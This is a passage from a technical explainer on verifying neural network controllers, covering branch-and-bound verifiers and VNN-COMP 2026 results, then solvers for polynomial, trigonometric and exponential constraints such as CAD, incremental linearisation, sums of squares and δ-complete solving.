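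Clip-and-Verify, a recent addition to α,β-CROWN, removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a violation before splitting again. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' claim that Clip-and-Verify cut running time by more than half on a set of stability proofs.

### Choosing where to split

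In the clamp, splitting on one ReLU finishes the proof of the upper bound, while splitting on the other leaves more work to do. In a large network, a bad choice near the top of the search tree adds much more work, because the verifier repeats the unnecessary steps in every branch below it.

A common heuristic, BaBSR, scores each unstable ReLU with a quick estimate of how much a split would improve the bounds. Filtered Smart Branching, the state-of-the-art heuristic in α,β-CROWN before the work of Davis and colleagues, shortlists ReLUs by that score and simulates a split on each. Davis and colleagues simulate two levels of splits instead of one, but only near the top of the search, where the extra time is most likely to help. They call this lookahead, a term from SAT solving.

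Lookahead in Marabou scores a simulated split by counting how many other ReLUs it settles. A split that settles *a* ReLUs in one case and *b* in the other scores *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Settling nine and one scores about 0.8, while settling five and five scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a verifier has to finish both cases. In its best result, lookahead solved 57% more instances than the existing heuristics.

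The simulated splits can also reveal facts about the whole problem. If a ReLU is active in both cases of a split, it is active everywhere, and the verifier never has to split on it. Davis and colleagues used such facts in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where a narrower range can lead to a looser bound. Suppose the output is −ReLU(z) and z lies between −3 and 2. CROWN's rule sets the slope to 0, and the upper bound on the output is 0. If the splits show that z is at least −1, the rule switches to slope 1, which gives a valid but looser upper bound of 1.

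### Clause learning with bound propagation

NeuralSAT is an SMT-based verifier with a similar design. It keeps the DPLL(T) search, with a Boolean variable for each unstable ReLU, but its theory solver relies mainly on bound propagation. If the output bounds rule out a violation, the SAT engine learns a clause. If the bounds determine whether other ReLUs are active or inactive, the solver fixes their variables. NeuralSAT also uses Gurobi to solve linear programs, and its developers do not tune it for individual benchmarks.

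α,β-CROWN has adopted a form of clause learning in return. Its BICCOS method turns a finished branch into a cut, a linear constraint that applies throughout the search. Let r be 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, and suppose the verifier has proved that no violation exists with ReLUs 3 and 8 active and ReLU 11 inactive. The cut is then:

r₃ + r₈ − r₁₁ ≤ 1

The combination just ruled out is the only whole-number assignment that violates this constraint. An SMT solver would write the same fact as the clause "3 is inactive, or 8 is inactive, or 11 is active". Because the constraint is an inequality, the verifier can also use it in bound propagation, with its own multiplier.

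*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* adds a SAT solver to both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Before the search begins, the verifier assumes each unstable ReLU is active and then inactive, runs a quick bound calculation for each case, and records what follows. In the clamp, if the first ReLU is inactive, then x ≤ −1, so the second must be inactive too. The verifier stores this as the clause "the first is active or the second is inactive". During the search, the SAT solver can discard a subproblem that contradicts the stored clauses without more arithmetic. It can also shorten cuts by removing assumptions that follow from others, and a shorter cut rules out more subproblems.

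With these additions, the two verifiers proved up to 34% more instances unsatisfiable. In the quick calculations, even Marabou limits the number of simplex pivots and moves on if it has found no contradiction by then.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100.

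| Place | Tool | Score | Bounds proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT also took the first three places in the extended track, which had six further benchmarks. NeuralSAT, which had come second in 2025, proved more bounds than PyRAT but lost points for 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Without those penalties it would have come third.

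SuperSimple does not split cases, so its results give a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample by gradient steps, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. It found nearly as many violations as the leading tools but only about a quarter as many proofs. The gap in proofs somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting, because the designers of several image benchmarks had removed instances that CROWN alone could prove.

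Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, whose earlier study with Tran found collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype, built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They mostly used the model Opus 4.8. The program combines established methods, including adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs that they describe as possibly new. Vibecheck received no penalties, but this is limited evidence that its proofs are correct, because on most benchmarks the organisers could detect a false proof only if another tool found a valid counterexample. Several organisers, including Bak, entered their own tools, although the results and scoring scripts are public.

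On ACAS Xu, with a time limit of 116 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each decided all 186 instances, proving 139 and finding violations in 47. NeuralSAT decided 183. PyRAT proved the first property for all 45 networks in under three seconds each, while Reluplex had taken 110 hours with four timeouts. The seventh property, on which Reluplex also timed out, is false, and the top three tools each found a violation in less than two seconds. Faster hardware accounts for part of the difference. SuperSimple proved only 54 of the 139 true properties, so most of these proofs still needed more than a single pass of linear bounds.

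Other benchmarks came closer to verifying a controller together with its plant:

| Benchmark | Question | Instances | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | Do neural safety certificates hold for control tasks with two to six state variables? | 12 | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT 12, PyRAT 11 |
| lsnc_relu | Is a quadrotor controller stable in a given region? | 80 | α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck 80, NNV 9, PyRAT 8 |
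| linearizenn | Does an aircraft taxiing controller stay close to a linear model? | 60 | 60 by eight tools, besides the sampling tool SobolBox |
| Adaptive cruise control | A nonlinear control property | 50 | α,β-CROWN 50, Vibecheck and PyRAT 49 |

In the quadrotor benchmark, only the top two tools produced any proofs; NNV and PyRAT found only violations. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the whole problem stays piecewise linear. A proof covers only this approximation, so extending it to the original equations requires a separate bound on the approximation error.

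In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and two other tools received credit for 17 violations each, but there are only 50 instances. At least one instance must therefore have been credited as both proved and violated. This can happen because the rules give full points to counterexamples that break a property only within a small numerical tolerance.

### Network sizes within reach

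For a controller with up to about six inputs and a few hundred ReLUs, the best verifiers can often decide a property over a large operating range within seconds or minutes. The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each, and those in cersyve have 1,000 to 4,000.

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a larger network is to verify. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and SobolBox and four other tools decided all 32 instances. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and the largest network in the competition, though some of those properties let only a single pixel vary. The number of unstable ReLUs is often a better guide, and that number grows as the input range widens.

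On two benchmarks of image classifiers with two to four million parameters, α,β-CROWN decided 160 of 200 and 177 of 200 instances involving tiny changes to an image, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. On a set of deliberately difficult image classifiers, it decided 38 of 60. The designers had included 18 of the 60 because the same tool had previously failed to decide them in 1,000 seconds.

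Other architectures are hard to verify at much smaller sizes. α,β-CROWN could not decide 77 of 200 instances on two vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, even though no pixel could change by more than 1/255 of its range. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the benchmark's designers had filtered out most instances with counterexamples, so the benchmark may not expose false proofs. No tool proved any property of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, although α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of 45 instances.

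A controller that reads camera images is hard to verify over its whole operating range because each pixel is an input. The taxiing benchmark reduces the verifier's inputs to four by placing a second network in front of the controller. This network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The proof therefore covers only images that this network can produce.

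## Polynomial terms

A ReLU network adds only linear constraints and case splits to a formula, but the plant often adds products of variables. Air drag grows with the square of speed. Kinetic energy is mv²/2, and a car braking at a constant rate a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a bound on energy or stopping distance contains v². When a controller's gain varies with the state, such as a steering gain that falls as speed rises, the command is a product of two different variables. Uncertain parameters have the same effect. If an engineer knows a truck's mass only to within a range, the equation for force multiplies two unknowns, mass and acceleration.

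Such terms add up to polynomials. Simplex cannot process them directly, because it needs every coefficient to be a constant.

### Real and integer polynomials

In 1948, Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that can decide any statement about polynomials over the real numbers, including statements with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Yuri Matiyasevich showed in 1970 that no such algorithm exists for the integers, even for statements without quantifiers. Every solver for integer polynomials must therefore fail on some questions, by running forever or by returning "unknown".

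The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 is easy to solve over the reals, for example with y and z equal to zero and x equal to the cube root of 79. Dančo, Chvalovský and Janota (2026) report in *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* that cvc5, MathSAT, Yices 2 and Z3 all failed to find an integer solution within three minutes, while their own solver found x = −19, y = 35, z = −33 in about 20 seconds.

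Fixed-point code avoids this problem because its registers hold finitely many values. For the plant, engineers normally use real variables, so Tarski's result applies.

### Dividing space into cells

The polynomial v² − 4v + 3 is zero at v = 1 and v = 3 and cannot change sign anywhere else. These roots divide the line into five pieces: the two roots, the interval between them and the two outer intervals. Testing one value in each piece, such as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, shows every sign the polynomial can take. The polynomial v² − 4v + 5 has no real roots, so the whole line is one piece. Its value at v = 0 is 5, so it is positive everywhere and v² − 4v + 5 ≤ 0 is unsatisfiable.

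Cylindrical algebraic decomposition (CAD), which George Collins published in 1975, extends this idea to any number of variables. It divides space into finitely many cells in which every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign, then tests one point per cell. It finds the cells by eliminating the variables one at a time. Each elimination produces new polynomials, whose roots mark where two curves can cross or where a curve can begin or end.

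A tyre uses the same grip for braking and cornering. Let b and c be the braking and cornering forces as fractions of the available grip, with signs for direction. The tyre holds as long as b² + c² < 1. An engineer asks whether it can hold while the controller commands b + c ≥ 1.5.

CAD first eliminates c. The circle b² + c² = 1 spans b = −1 to b = 1, and it never meets the line b + c = 1.5 because 2b² − 3b + 1.25 = 0 has no real solution. The points −1 and 1 therefore divide the b axis into five pieces, counting the points themselves. Above each piece, the circle and the line divide the c direction into three to seven cells, 23 in total. CAD tests one point in each cell. None of these points satisfies both constraints, so the query is unsatisfiable.

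The computation required rises steeply with the number of variables. Promies, Nalbach and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, describe doubly exponential worst-case growth of d^(2ⁿ) for n variables and polynomials of degree d. For degree 2, this is 256 with three variables and about 4.3 billion with five.

### Building cells only where the search fails

NLSAT, a procedure by Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura, assigns truth values to constraints and real numbers to variables in the same search. It computes a cell only when an assignment fails, instead of constructing the whole decomposition in advance.

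In the tyre example, NLSAT might first try b = 0. Then c must be at least 1.5 while c² is below 1, which is impossible. Using the same projection polynomials as CAD, the solver finds that this conflict holds for every b between −1 and 1, and it learns a clause that excludes the whole interval. If it tries b = 2 next, c² would have to be less than −3, which is also impossible. This conflict holds for every b above 1, so the solver excludes all of those values together, a step that Promies and colleagues use as their illustration. Trying −2, −1 and 1 rules out the rest of the line, so the solver tries five values of b instead of testing 23 cells.

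Cylindrical algebraic coverings use similar guesses to decide a conjunction of constraints. The solver picks a value for one variable, tries to extend the assignment to the next variable, and generalises each failure to an interval of values that also fail. It returns "unsatisfiable" once these intervals cover the whole real line. According to *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (2020), the cells may overlap, whereas CAD requires them to be disjoint. In *Extensions of the Cylindrical Algebraic Covering Method for Quantifiers* (2024), Nalbach and Kremer extended the method to formulas with quantifiers and disjunctions.

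These methods sometimes must calculate with irrational numbers. If a formula requires x² = 2, the solver can store the positive solution as "the root of x² − 2 between 1 and 2" and calculate with it exactly, but this is slower than working with fractions. Their worst-case complexity also remains doubly exponential. Even so, *Using GPUs And LLMs Can Be Satisfying for Nonlinear Real Arithmetic Problems* (2026) describes complete techniques of this kind as central to many solvers, including cvc5, SMT-RAT, Yices2 and Z3.

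Promies and colleagues reduced the computation needed by replacing some curved cell boundaries with straight ones slightly further in. The search then needs more cells because they are smaller, but each takes less time to compute. They tested the change in SMT-RAT, which tries several faster methods first and constructed cells on only 1,684 of the 12,154 problems in the standard library. With one minute per problem, the best variant solved 58 more of these 1,684 than the original method, 28 of them unsatisfiable. Straight boundaries can also make the solver construct an endless series of shrinking cells that approach the true boundary without reaching it. To guarantee termination, the solver has to stop using straight boundaries after a finite number of cells.

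### Incremental linearisation

Incremental linearisation leaves most of the work to a linear solver:

1. Replace each product with a new variable and solve the resulting linear formula.
2. If it is unsatisfiable, return "unsatisfiable".
3. Otherwise, calculate the true products from the proposed values. If they satisfy the original formula, return "satisfiable".
4. If they do not, add a lemma, a linear constraint that the true product always satisfies but the proposed values violate. Return to step 1.

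The answer in step 2 is sound because the linear formula, with all its lemmas, is a relaxation of the original. MathSAT uses this method, and cvc5 combines it with coverings.

Take the query v² − 4v + 5 ≤ 0 again. With s in place of v², it becomes s − 4v + 5 ≤ 0. The linear solver proposes v = 2 and s = 0, which satisfy the constraint because 0 − 8 + 5 = −3. But the square of 2 is 4, so this solution is false. The solver adds the tangent to the curve v² at v = 2:

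s ≥ 4v − 4

The tangent never rises above the curve, because v² − (4v − 4) = (v − 2)² ≥ 0. Adding the lemma to the query gives 1 ≤ 0, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The infeasibility proof consists of the lemma and the multipliers 1 and 1.

The number of rounds depends on which values the linear solver proposes. If it had started with v = 3 and s = 0, the tangent at v = 3 would be s ≥ 6v − 9. Combined with the query, this only implies v ≤ 2, so the solver would need at least one more lemma.

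Adding tangents never settles some queries. For example, v² − 4v + 4 ≤ 0 has no solution with v > 2, because the left side is (v − 2)². A tangent at v = 3 rules out values above 2.5, and a tangent at 2.5 rules out those above 2.25. Each further tangent at the upper end of the remaining interval halves it but never empties it. CAD settles the same query by testing one value above 2.

The two queries differ in how close their expressions come to zero. The first expression, v² − 4v + 5, is never less than 1. The tangent at p lies (v − p)² below the curve, so it rules out every v within a distance of 1 from p. The second expression comes arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite set of tangents is enough.

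The loop can also fail to terminate on satisfiable queries. For example, v² = 2 has only irrational solutions, but the linear solver proposes fractions. In *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization*, Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues (2018) stop the loop when it exceeds a limit on time, memory or rounds. They also use a separate test that can show that a solution exists without computing it. Their paper extends the method from products to sines and exponentials.

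### Stopping distance

A tangent provides a lower bound on v², but a braking property needs an upper bound. Suppose a car keeps a gap of one second to a stationary obstacle, which is v metres at a speed of v metres per second. If it brakes at 5 m/s² without delay, it stops in v²/10 metres. The engineer wants to prove that this distance never exceeds the gap at speeds from 0 to 10 m/s. The negated property is:

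s/10 > v, with 0 ≤ v ≤ 10

The linear solver might propose v = 5 and s = 100, a stopping distance of 10 metres. The true distance is 2.5 metres. No tangent can exclude this false solution, because tangents only prevent s from being too small. The solver needs a secant, a straight line through two points of the curve. Between those points, a secant lies on or above v². The secant from 0 to 10 gives:

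if 0 ≤ v ≤ 10, then s ≤ 10v

The stopping distance is therefore at most v, so the negated property is unsatisfiable. Without the condition on v, the property would fail at 20 m/s, where the car would need 40 metres to stop but have only 20.

The secant is exact at 0 and 10 m/s but too high between them. At 5 m/s, it allows a stopping distance of 5 metres, twice the true value. If a property needs more precision, the solver can add a point at 5 m/s and use two secants, s ≤ 5v below it and s ≤ 15v − 50 above it. The largest error in the stopping distance then falls from 2.5 metres to about 0.6. Halving the width of every piece divides the error by four but doubles the number of cases.

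### Products of two variables

For a product of two variables, the corresponding bounds are named after Garth McCormick, who published them in 1976. Suppose a gain k lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and a deviation x between 0 and 2. Let m stand for their product kx. Both x and k − 0.5 are at least zero, so their product is too, and multiplying out gives m ≥ 0.5x. The other three pairs of limits work in the same way:

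m ≥ 0.5x, m ≥ 2k + 1.5x − 3

m ≤ 1.5x, m ≤ 2k + 0.5x − 1

These constraints determine m exactly whenever k or x is at one of its limits. They are loosest in the middle of both ranges, at k = 1 and x = 1, where the true product is 1 but m can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5. The largest error is a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths, so narrower ranges give tighter bounds. If both factors are the same variable, the constraints become the tangents at the two ends of its range and the secant between them.

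McCormick's constraints need limits on both variables from the start. Incremental linearisation can instead add planes at the points where the linear solver proposes an incorrect product. If it proposes k = 1, x = 1 and m = 0, the solver adds lemmas such as "if k ≥ 1 and x ≥ 1, then m ≥ k + x − 1". Dančo and colleagues note that these tangent lemmas are the McCormick bounds evaluated at the proposed point. Because the lemmas are conditional, the SAT engine has to consider several regions.

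Longer products need further variables. To represent xyz, the solver can define d = xy and then linearise dz. The error in d carries over into the second product, so a plant equation with long products may need many lemmas.

Linearisation suits a closed loop that combines a large ReLU network with a few nonlinear plant equations. The network may add hundreds of variables to the formula, but it adds no products of variables, so the solver can refine only the products in the plant equations. CAD is a poor match for such a formula because its worst-case running time grows with the total number of variables.

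### Sums of squares

The query v² − 4v + 5 ≤ 0 also has a proof that needs neither cells nor lemmas:

v² − 4v + 5 = (v − 2)² + 1

The right side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative, and here it is at least 1. For larger polynomials, a program can search for a sum of squares by choosing a list z of monomials, such as 1 and v, and writing the polynomial as zᵀQz with a symmetric matrix Q. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that zᵀQz is at least 0 whatever numbers z contains, the polynomial is a sum of squares. In the example, Q has the rows (5, −2) and (−2, 1). Finding such a Q is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that has efficient numerical methods.

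If a property holds only within certain limits, its proof must also use those limits. The stopping-distance property follows from multiplying v ≥ 0 by 10 − v ≥ 0, which gives 10v − v² ≥ 0. Monniaux points out that if the linear constraints define a bounded region and there is only one nonlinear constraint, products of the linear constraints are always enough to prove unsatisfiability, although the proof may need products of many factors. Sum-of-squares proofs are more general because they can also use products of constraints and squared polynomials. Control engineers often use them to find polynomial barrier functions, which prove safety over all time.

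The numerical methods work in floating-point arithmetic, so they return a Q that satisfies the equations only approximately. The error can invalidate a proof. For example, v² − 4v + 4 equals (v − 2)², but if rounding changes the constant term to 3.999999, the polynomial is slightly negative at v = 2 and no longer a sum of squares. A reliable proof therefore requires converting Q to fractions and checking it in exact arithmetic. Small corrections to Q usually do no harm if the polynomial stays some margin above zero, as v² − 4v + 5 does, but they may leave no valid proof if there is no margin.

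A polynomial can also be non-negative everywhere without being a sum of squares. Theodore Motzkin gave the example x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − 3x²y² + 1 in 1967. A failed search for a sum-of-squares form therefore does not show that the bound is false.

| Method | Complete over the reals? | Cost | Effect of more variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | Yes | Constructs every cell | Doubly exponential growth in the worst case |
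| NLSAT and coverings | Yes | Constructs cells around failed guesses | Same worst case, often far fewer cells |
| Incremental linearisation | No | One linear SMT problem per round | Moderate if few variables occur in products |
| McCormick bounds with splitting | No, may fail without a margin | Four constraints per product and region | Number of regions can grow exponentially |
| Sums of squares | No, for a fixed degree | One semidefinite program | For degree 4, Q has 66 rows with 10 variables and 1,326 with 50 |

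### Competition results

SMT-COMP calls polynomial arithmetic over the reals, without quantifiers, QF_NRA. SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Single Query Track)* (2024) lists these results for 3,104 benchmarks with a limit of 20 minutes each:

| Solver | Solved | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Solved within 24 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3-alpha | 2,813 | 1,418 | 1,395 | 2,430 |
| cvc5 | 2,788 | 1,360 | 1,428 | 2,516 |
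| Yices2 | 2,693 | 1,362 | 1,331 | 2,584 |
| SMT-RAT | 2,579 | 1,289 | 1,290 | 2,272 |
| SMTInterpol | 559 | 24 | 535 | 541 |

None of the five solvers received an error penalty. cvc5 proved the most problems unsatisfiable, 1,428 of 1,466, which makes it the strongest of the group for safety proofs on this set. Its combination of linearisation and coverings may have helped, but the solvers differ in many other ways. SMTInterpol solved more than a third of the unsatisfiable problems but almost none of the satisfiable ones.

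In the model-validation track of SMT-COMP (2025), SMT-RAT answered 2,090 of 2,777 problems correctly and cvc5 answered 2,017. Yices2 answered slightly more correctly, 2,105, but also made 435 errors. An engineer should therefore check a solver's values by substituting them into the formula before treating them as a violation of the bound.

SMT-RAT had done better a year earlier, solving 2,471 of 2,766 problems in SMT-COMP's *QF_NRA (Model Validation Track)* (2024). Its timeouts hardly changed, from 164 to 161. Most of the drop came from problems on which SMT-RAT stopped early without a correct answer. cvc5 improved slightly over the same period, from 1,976 problems solved.

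Success rates are lower for polynomials over the integers. Dančo and colleagues ran five solvers on 25,444 library problems for three minutes each, and the best, Z3, solved 19,205, or about 75%. Their own solver, which relies on incremental linearisation, solved 14,086 in its best overall configuration. It clearly beat the others only on a family of 1,100 number-theory problems, many of them about sums of cubes, where it solved more than half and no other solver solved more than 171. Dančo and colleagues attribute this to secant lemmas for whole powers such as x³, which give upper as well as lower bounds. The other solvers did better on several large families of satisfiable problems, partly because they can translate integers into short bit strings and search for small solutions directly.

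## Sines, exponentials and smooth activation functions

Many plants have dynamics that polynomial arithmetic cannot express. A vehicle with speed v and heading θ moves along one axis at v cos θ and along the other at v sin θ. Gravity accelerates an inverted pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle. In a pendulum benchmark that Akinwande and colleagues use, the angular acceleration is 2 sin θ + 8u, where u is the torque.

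The sine is not a polynomial, because it has infinitely many roots and a nonzero polynomial has only finitely many. If a formula uses the heading θ only through sin θ and cos θ, engineers can replace them with two variables s and c that satisfy s² + c² = 1, and the formula stays polynomial. This does not work if θ itself also appears, for example because the controller reads θ or because the next heading is θ + 0.2u.

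Controllers introduce exponentials through their activation functions. The sigmoid, eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh z = (eᶻ − e⁻ᶻ)/(eᶻ + e⁻ᶻ), rises from −1 to 1. One reason to use tanh is that it limits the command. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) puts a scaled tanh on the controller's output, so the command cannot exceed what the motor can deliver and a solver does not have to prove that limit.

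### What an exact solver could decide

Polynomial arithmetic over the reals is decidable, but adding the sine function makes it undecidable when the variables are unbounded, because the sine can be used to define the integers. The constraints 3 ≤ p ≤ 4 and sin p = 0 force p to equal π, and sin(px) = 0 is then true exactly when x is an integer. Adding one such constraint for each variable restricts x³ + y³ + z³ = 79 to integer solutions, even though the variables range over the reals. A solver that could decide all such formulas could also decide whether any polynomial equation has an integer solution, which Matiyasevich proved impossible.

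Nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and exponentials. Tarski posed this problem, and it has been open since the 1950s. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that it is closely tied to neural network verification. In one direction the link is simple. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could also verify sigmoid networks, because y = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1) means the same as y(eᶻ + 1) = eᶻ, and it could verify tanh networks in the same way.

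They also proved the converse, but for networks that may combine sigmoid, tanh and ReLU with a fourth activation function, ln(ReLU(z) + 1). A logarithm lets linear constraints express products, because for non-negative a, b and c, ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) = ln(1 + c) exactly when (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + c. The equivalence therefore does not show that a network with only sigmoids is as hard to verify as Tarski's problem.

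There is some reason to think the problem is decidable for sigmoid networks. *Verisig* (2018), which presents a verifier for sigmoid controllers, points out that this is the case if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about exponentials, is true. Over an unbounded domain, verification is undecidable with sine terms, but the question is open for tanh activations alone, although Hu and colleagues describe both cases as undecidable.

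### Answers up to a tolerance

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, made the problem decidable by changing the question. Every variable must lie in a bounded interval, and the user chooses a small positive number δ. The method first rewrites each constraint as an equation f = 0. An inequality g ≥ 0, for example, becomes g − v = 0 with a new variable v that cannot be negative. It then loosens each equation to |f| ≤ δ. The solver has two possible answers:

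- "Unsatisfiable" means that the original formula has no solution.
- "δ-satisfiable" means that the loosened formula has a solution.

If both statements are true, the solver may return either.

The constraint sin x ≥ 1 + 10⁻⁹, with x between 0 and 3, has no solution, because the sine never exceeds 1. With δ = 10⁻⁶, the loosened version only requires sin x to be at least 1 + 10⁻⁹ − 10⁻⁶, or about 0.999999, and every x within about 0.0014 of π/2 satisfies that. The solver may therefore return "δ-satisfiable" with x = 1.57, although sin 1.57 is about 0.9999997 and does not satisfy the original constraint. With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, even the loosened constraint has no solution, so the solver has to return "unsatisfiable".

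A simple but slow procedure shows why the new question is decidable. For a conjunction of equations, it works like this:

1. Lay a grid over the domain, fine enough that no f changes by δ/4 or more between any point and some nearby grid point. The functions are continuous and the domain is bounded, so such a grid exists, and a program can calculate the spacing.
2. Evaluate every f at every grid point with an error below δ/8.
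3. If all the results at some grid point are smaller than δ/2 in absolute value, return "δ-satisfiable". The true values there are below 5δ/8.
4. Otherwise, return "unsatisfiable". At each grid point, some f has a true value of at least 3δ/8, so it stays above δ/8 at all the points nearby and cannot be zero.

Under mild technical conditions, the problem is NP-complete for formulas with polynomials, sines and exponentials. ReLU verification is also NP-complete, so by this measure using smooth functions sacrifices exactness without increasing worst-case complexity. Gao and colleagues also allow solutions of differential equations, which describe plants in continuous time, and the problem then becomes PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

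An "unsatisfiable" answer applies to the original formula, so for a safety check it is as good as one from an exact solver. A "δ-satisfiable" answer indicates only a possible violation, so the engineer has to run the controller on the returned values and, if the bound holds there, try again with a smaller δ.

Gao and colleagues argue that even a false alarm is useful, because a system that becomes unsafe after a tiny change is hardly safe in practice. This is convincing if δ is small compared with the real uncertainties. However, δ loosens every equation in the formula, and the effects can add up. For example, the deviation in the lane-keeping plant without its controller grows by a fifth at each step, so loosening each of ten successive copies of the plant by δ can shift the final deviation by about 26δ.

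A δ-solver may never prove some true bounds. The clamped loop has no margin at a deviation of 2, so the loosened version of x′ > 2 has a solution for every positive δ. The solver may therefore raise a false alarm however small δ is, even though simplex proves the bound.

### Pruning and branching

A grid with a spacing close to δ has far too many points for practical use. dReal, which Gao, Clarke and Soonho Kong presented in 2013, uses interval constraint propagation instead. Within the DPLL(T) scheme, its theory solver keeps a list of boxes, each consisting of one interval per variable, and repeats these steps:

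1. Take a box from the list and prune it. For each constraint, cut off parts of the intervals where interval arithmetic shows that the constraint cannot hold. Continue until no constraint removes anything more.
2. If nothing is left of the box, discard it.
3. If one of its sides is still at least ε long, split the box in two and return both parts to the list.
4. Otherwise, return "δ-satisfiable" with this box.

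If the list runs out, the answer is "unsatisfiable".

Engineers often replace sin θ with θ when an angle is small. Suppose an engineer claims that this changes the value by at most 0.2 for angles between 0 and 1 radian. The negated claim is θ > sin θ + 0.2. The sine is at least 0 on this range, so θ must be greater than 0.2. The sine is then at least sin 0.2, or about 0.199, so θ must be greater than 0.399. Repeating this step raises the lower bound to 0.588, 0.755, 0.885, 0.974 and 1.027. The last number is above 1, so the interval is empty, and the solver has proved the claim without splitting the interval.

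If the engineer had claimed an error of at most 0.15, pruning would stop near 0.98, because the claim is false from there to 1. The solver would then split the remaining interval until a piece was shorter than ε, and report it as a possible violation.

Gao and colleagues prove that a pruning rule gives correct answers in this scheme if and only if it never enlarges a box, never removes a solution, and never keeps a box that interval arithmetic can rule out. Removing a solution is the most dangerous error for a safety proof, because it can make the solver return "unsatisfiable" when the bound is false.

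The box size ε must be small enough that no f changes by δ or more across a box. If the functions have slopes of about 1 and δ is 10⁻⁶, ε is also about 10⁻⁶. Covering a range of length 1 could then take a million boxes for one variable and 10²⁴ for four, unless pruning removes large parts of the domain early.

### Enclosing a curve between lines

A verifier can also replace each curve with straight lines above and below it, which turns the formula back into linear arithmetic. The simplest such line is a chord, the secant between the two ends of an interval. On an interval of width h, the distance between a curve f and its chord is at most

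h²/8 · M

where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative f″ on the interval. For the sine, M is at most 1. If n equal pieces cover the range from 0 to π, each has width π/n and the error is at most π²/(8n²). With 11 pieces this is about 0.0102, and with 12 it is about 0.0086, so 12 pieces are needed to keep the error below 0.01.

The sine is concave between 0 and π, so each chord lies on or below the curve. Raising the chord by 0.0086 gives a line above the curve. The formula replaces sin x with a new variable s and adds an "or" with 12 cases, each of which limits x to one piece and s to the strip between the two lines. The sine is irrational at most of the points where the pieces meet, so the verifier has to round the lower lines down and the upper lines up.

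This formula is a relaxation, so a solution may lie in the strip but not on the curve. Alarms therefore need checking here as well.

Sloping lines need far fewer pieces than plain intervals. An interval gives only the smallest and largest value on a piece, so near x = 0, where the sine has a slope of 1, the interval's width is about h, the length of the piece. Keeping that width below 0.01 everywhere takes 315 equal pieces, compared with 12 for sloping lines. A grid over four such variables would have about ten billion cells instead of 20,736. The difference is smaller in practice because dReal's pruning does much better than a fixed grid, but these figures show why dReal can need much more computation.

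### Refining the pieces

Most properties do not need the same precision everywhere, so verifiers start with large pieces and split only those that leave the answer open. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. For the plant's equations, they use the tangent plane at the centre of each region plus an interval for the error. In one variable, such a tangent has the same error limit as a chord, h²/8 · M. Each region then has one of three outcomes:

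- The linear bounds prove the property throughout the region.
- The property fails even with the bounds most favourable to it, so the violation is real.
- Neither is the case, and the verifier splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

In the second outcome, the alarm comes with a proof, which a δ-satisfiable answer lacks. In the tests, the verifier created its smallest regions where the property was close to failing.

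Incremental linearisation instead adds new lines at the values for which the linear solver proposed a wrong sine or exponential.

Unlike a ReLU, a sine or sigmoid stays curved no matter how many times its input range is split, so the error of a linear approximation never reaches zero. Branch and bound is therefore not complete for smooth functions, and the verifier can keep splitting forever when a bound is true but holds with no margin.

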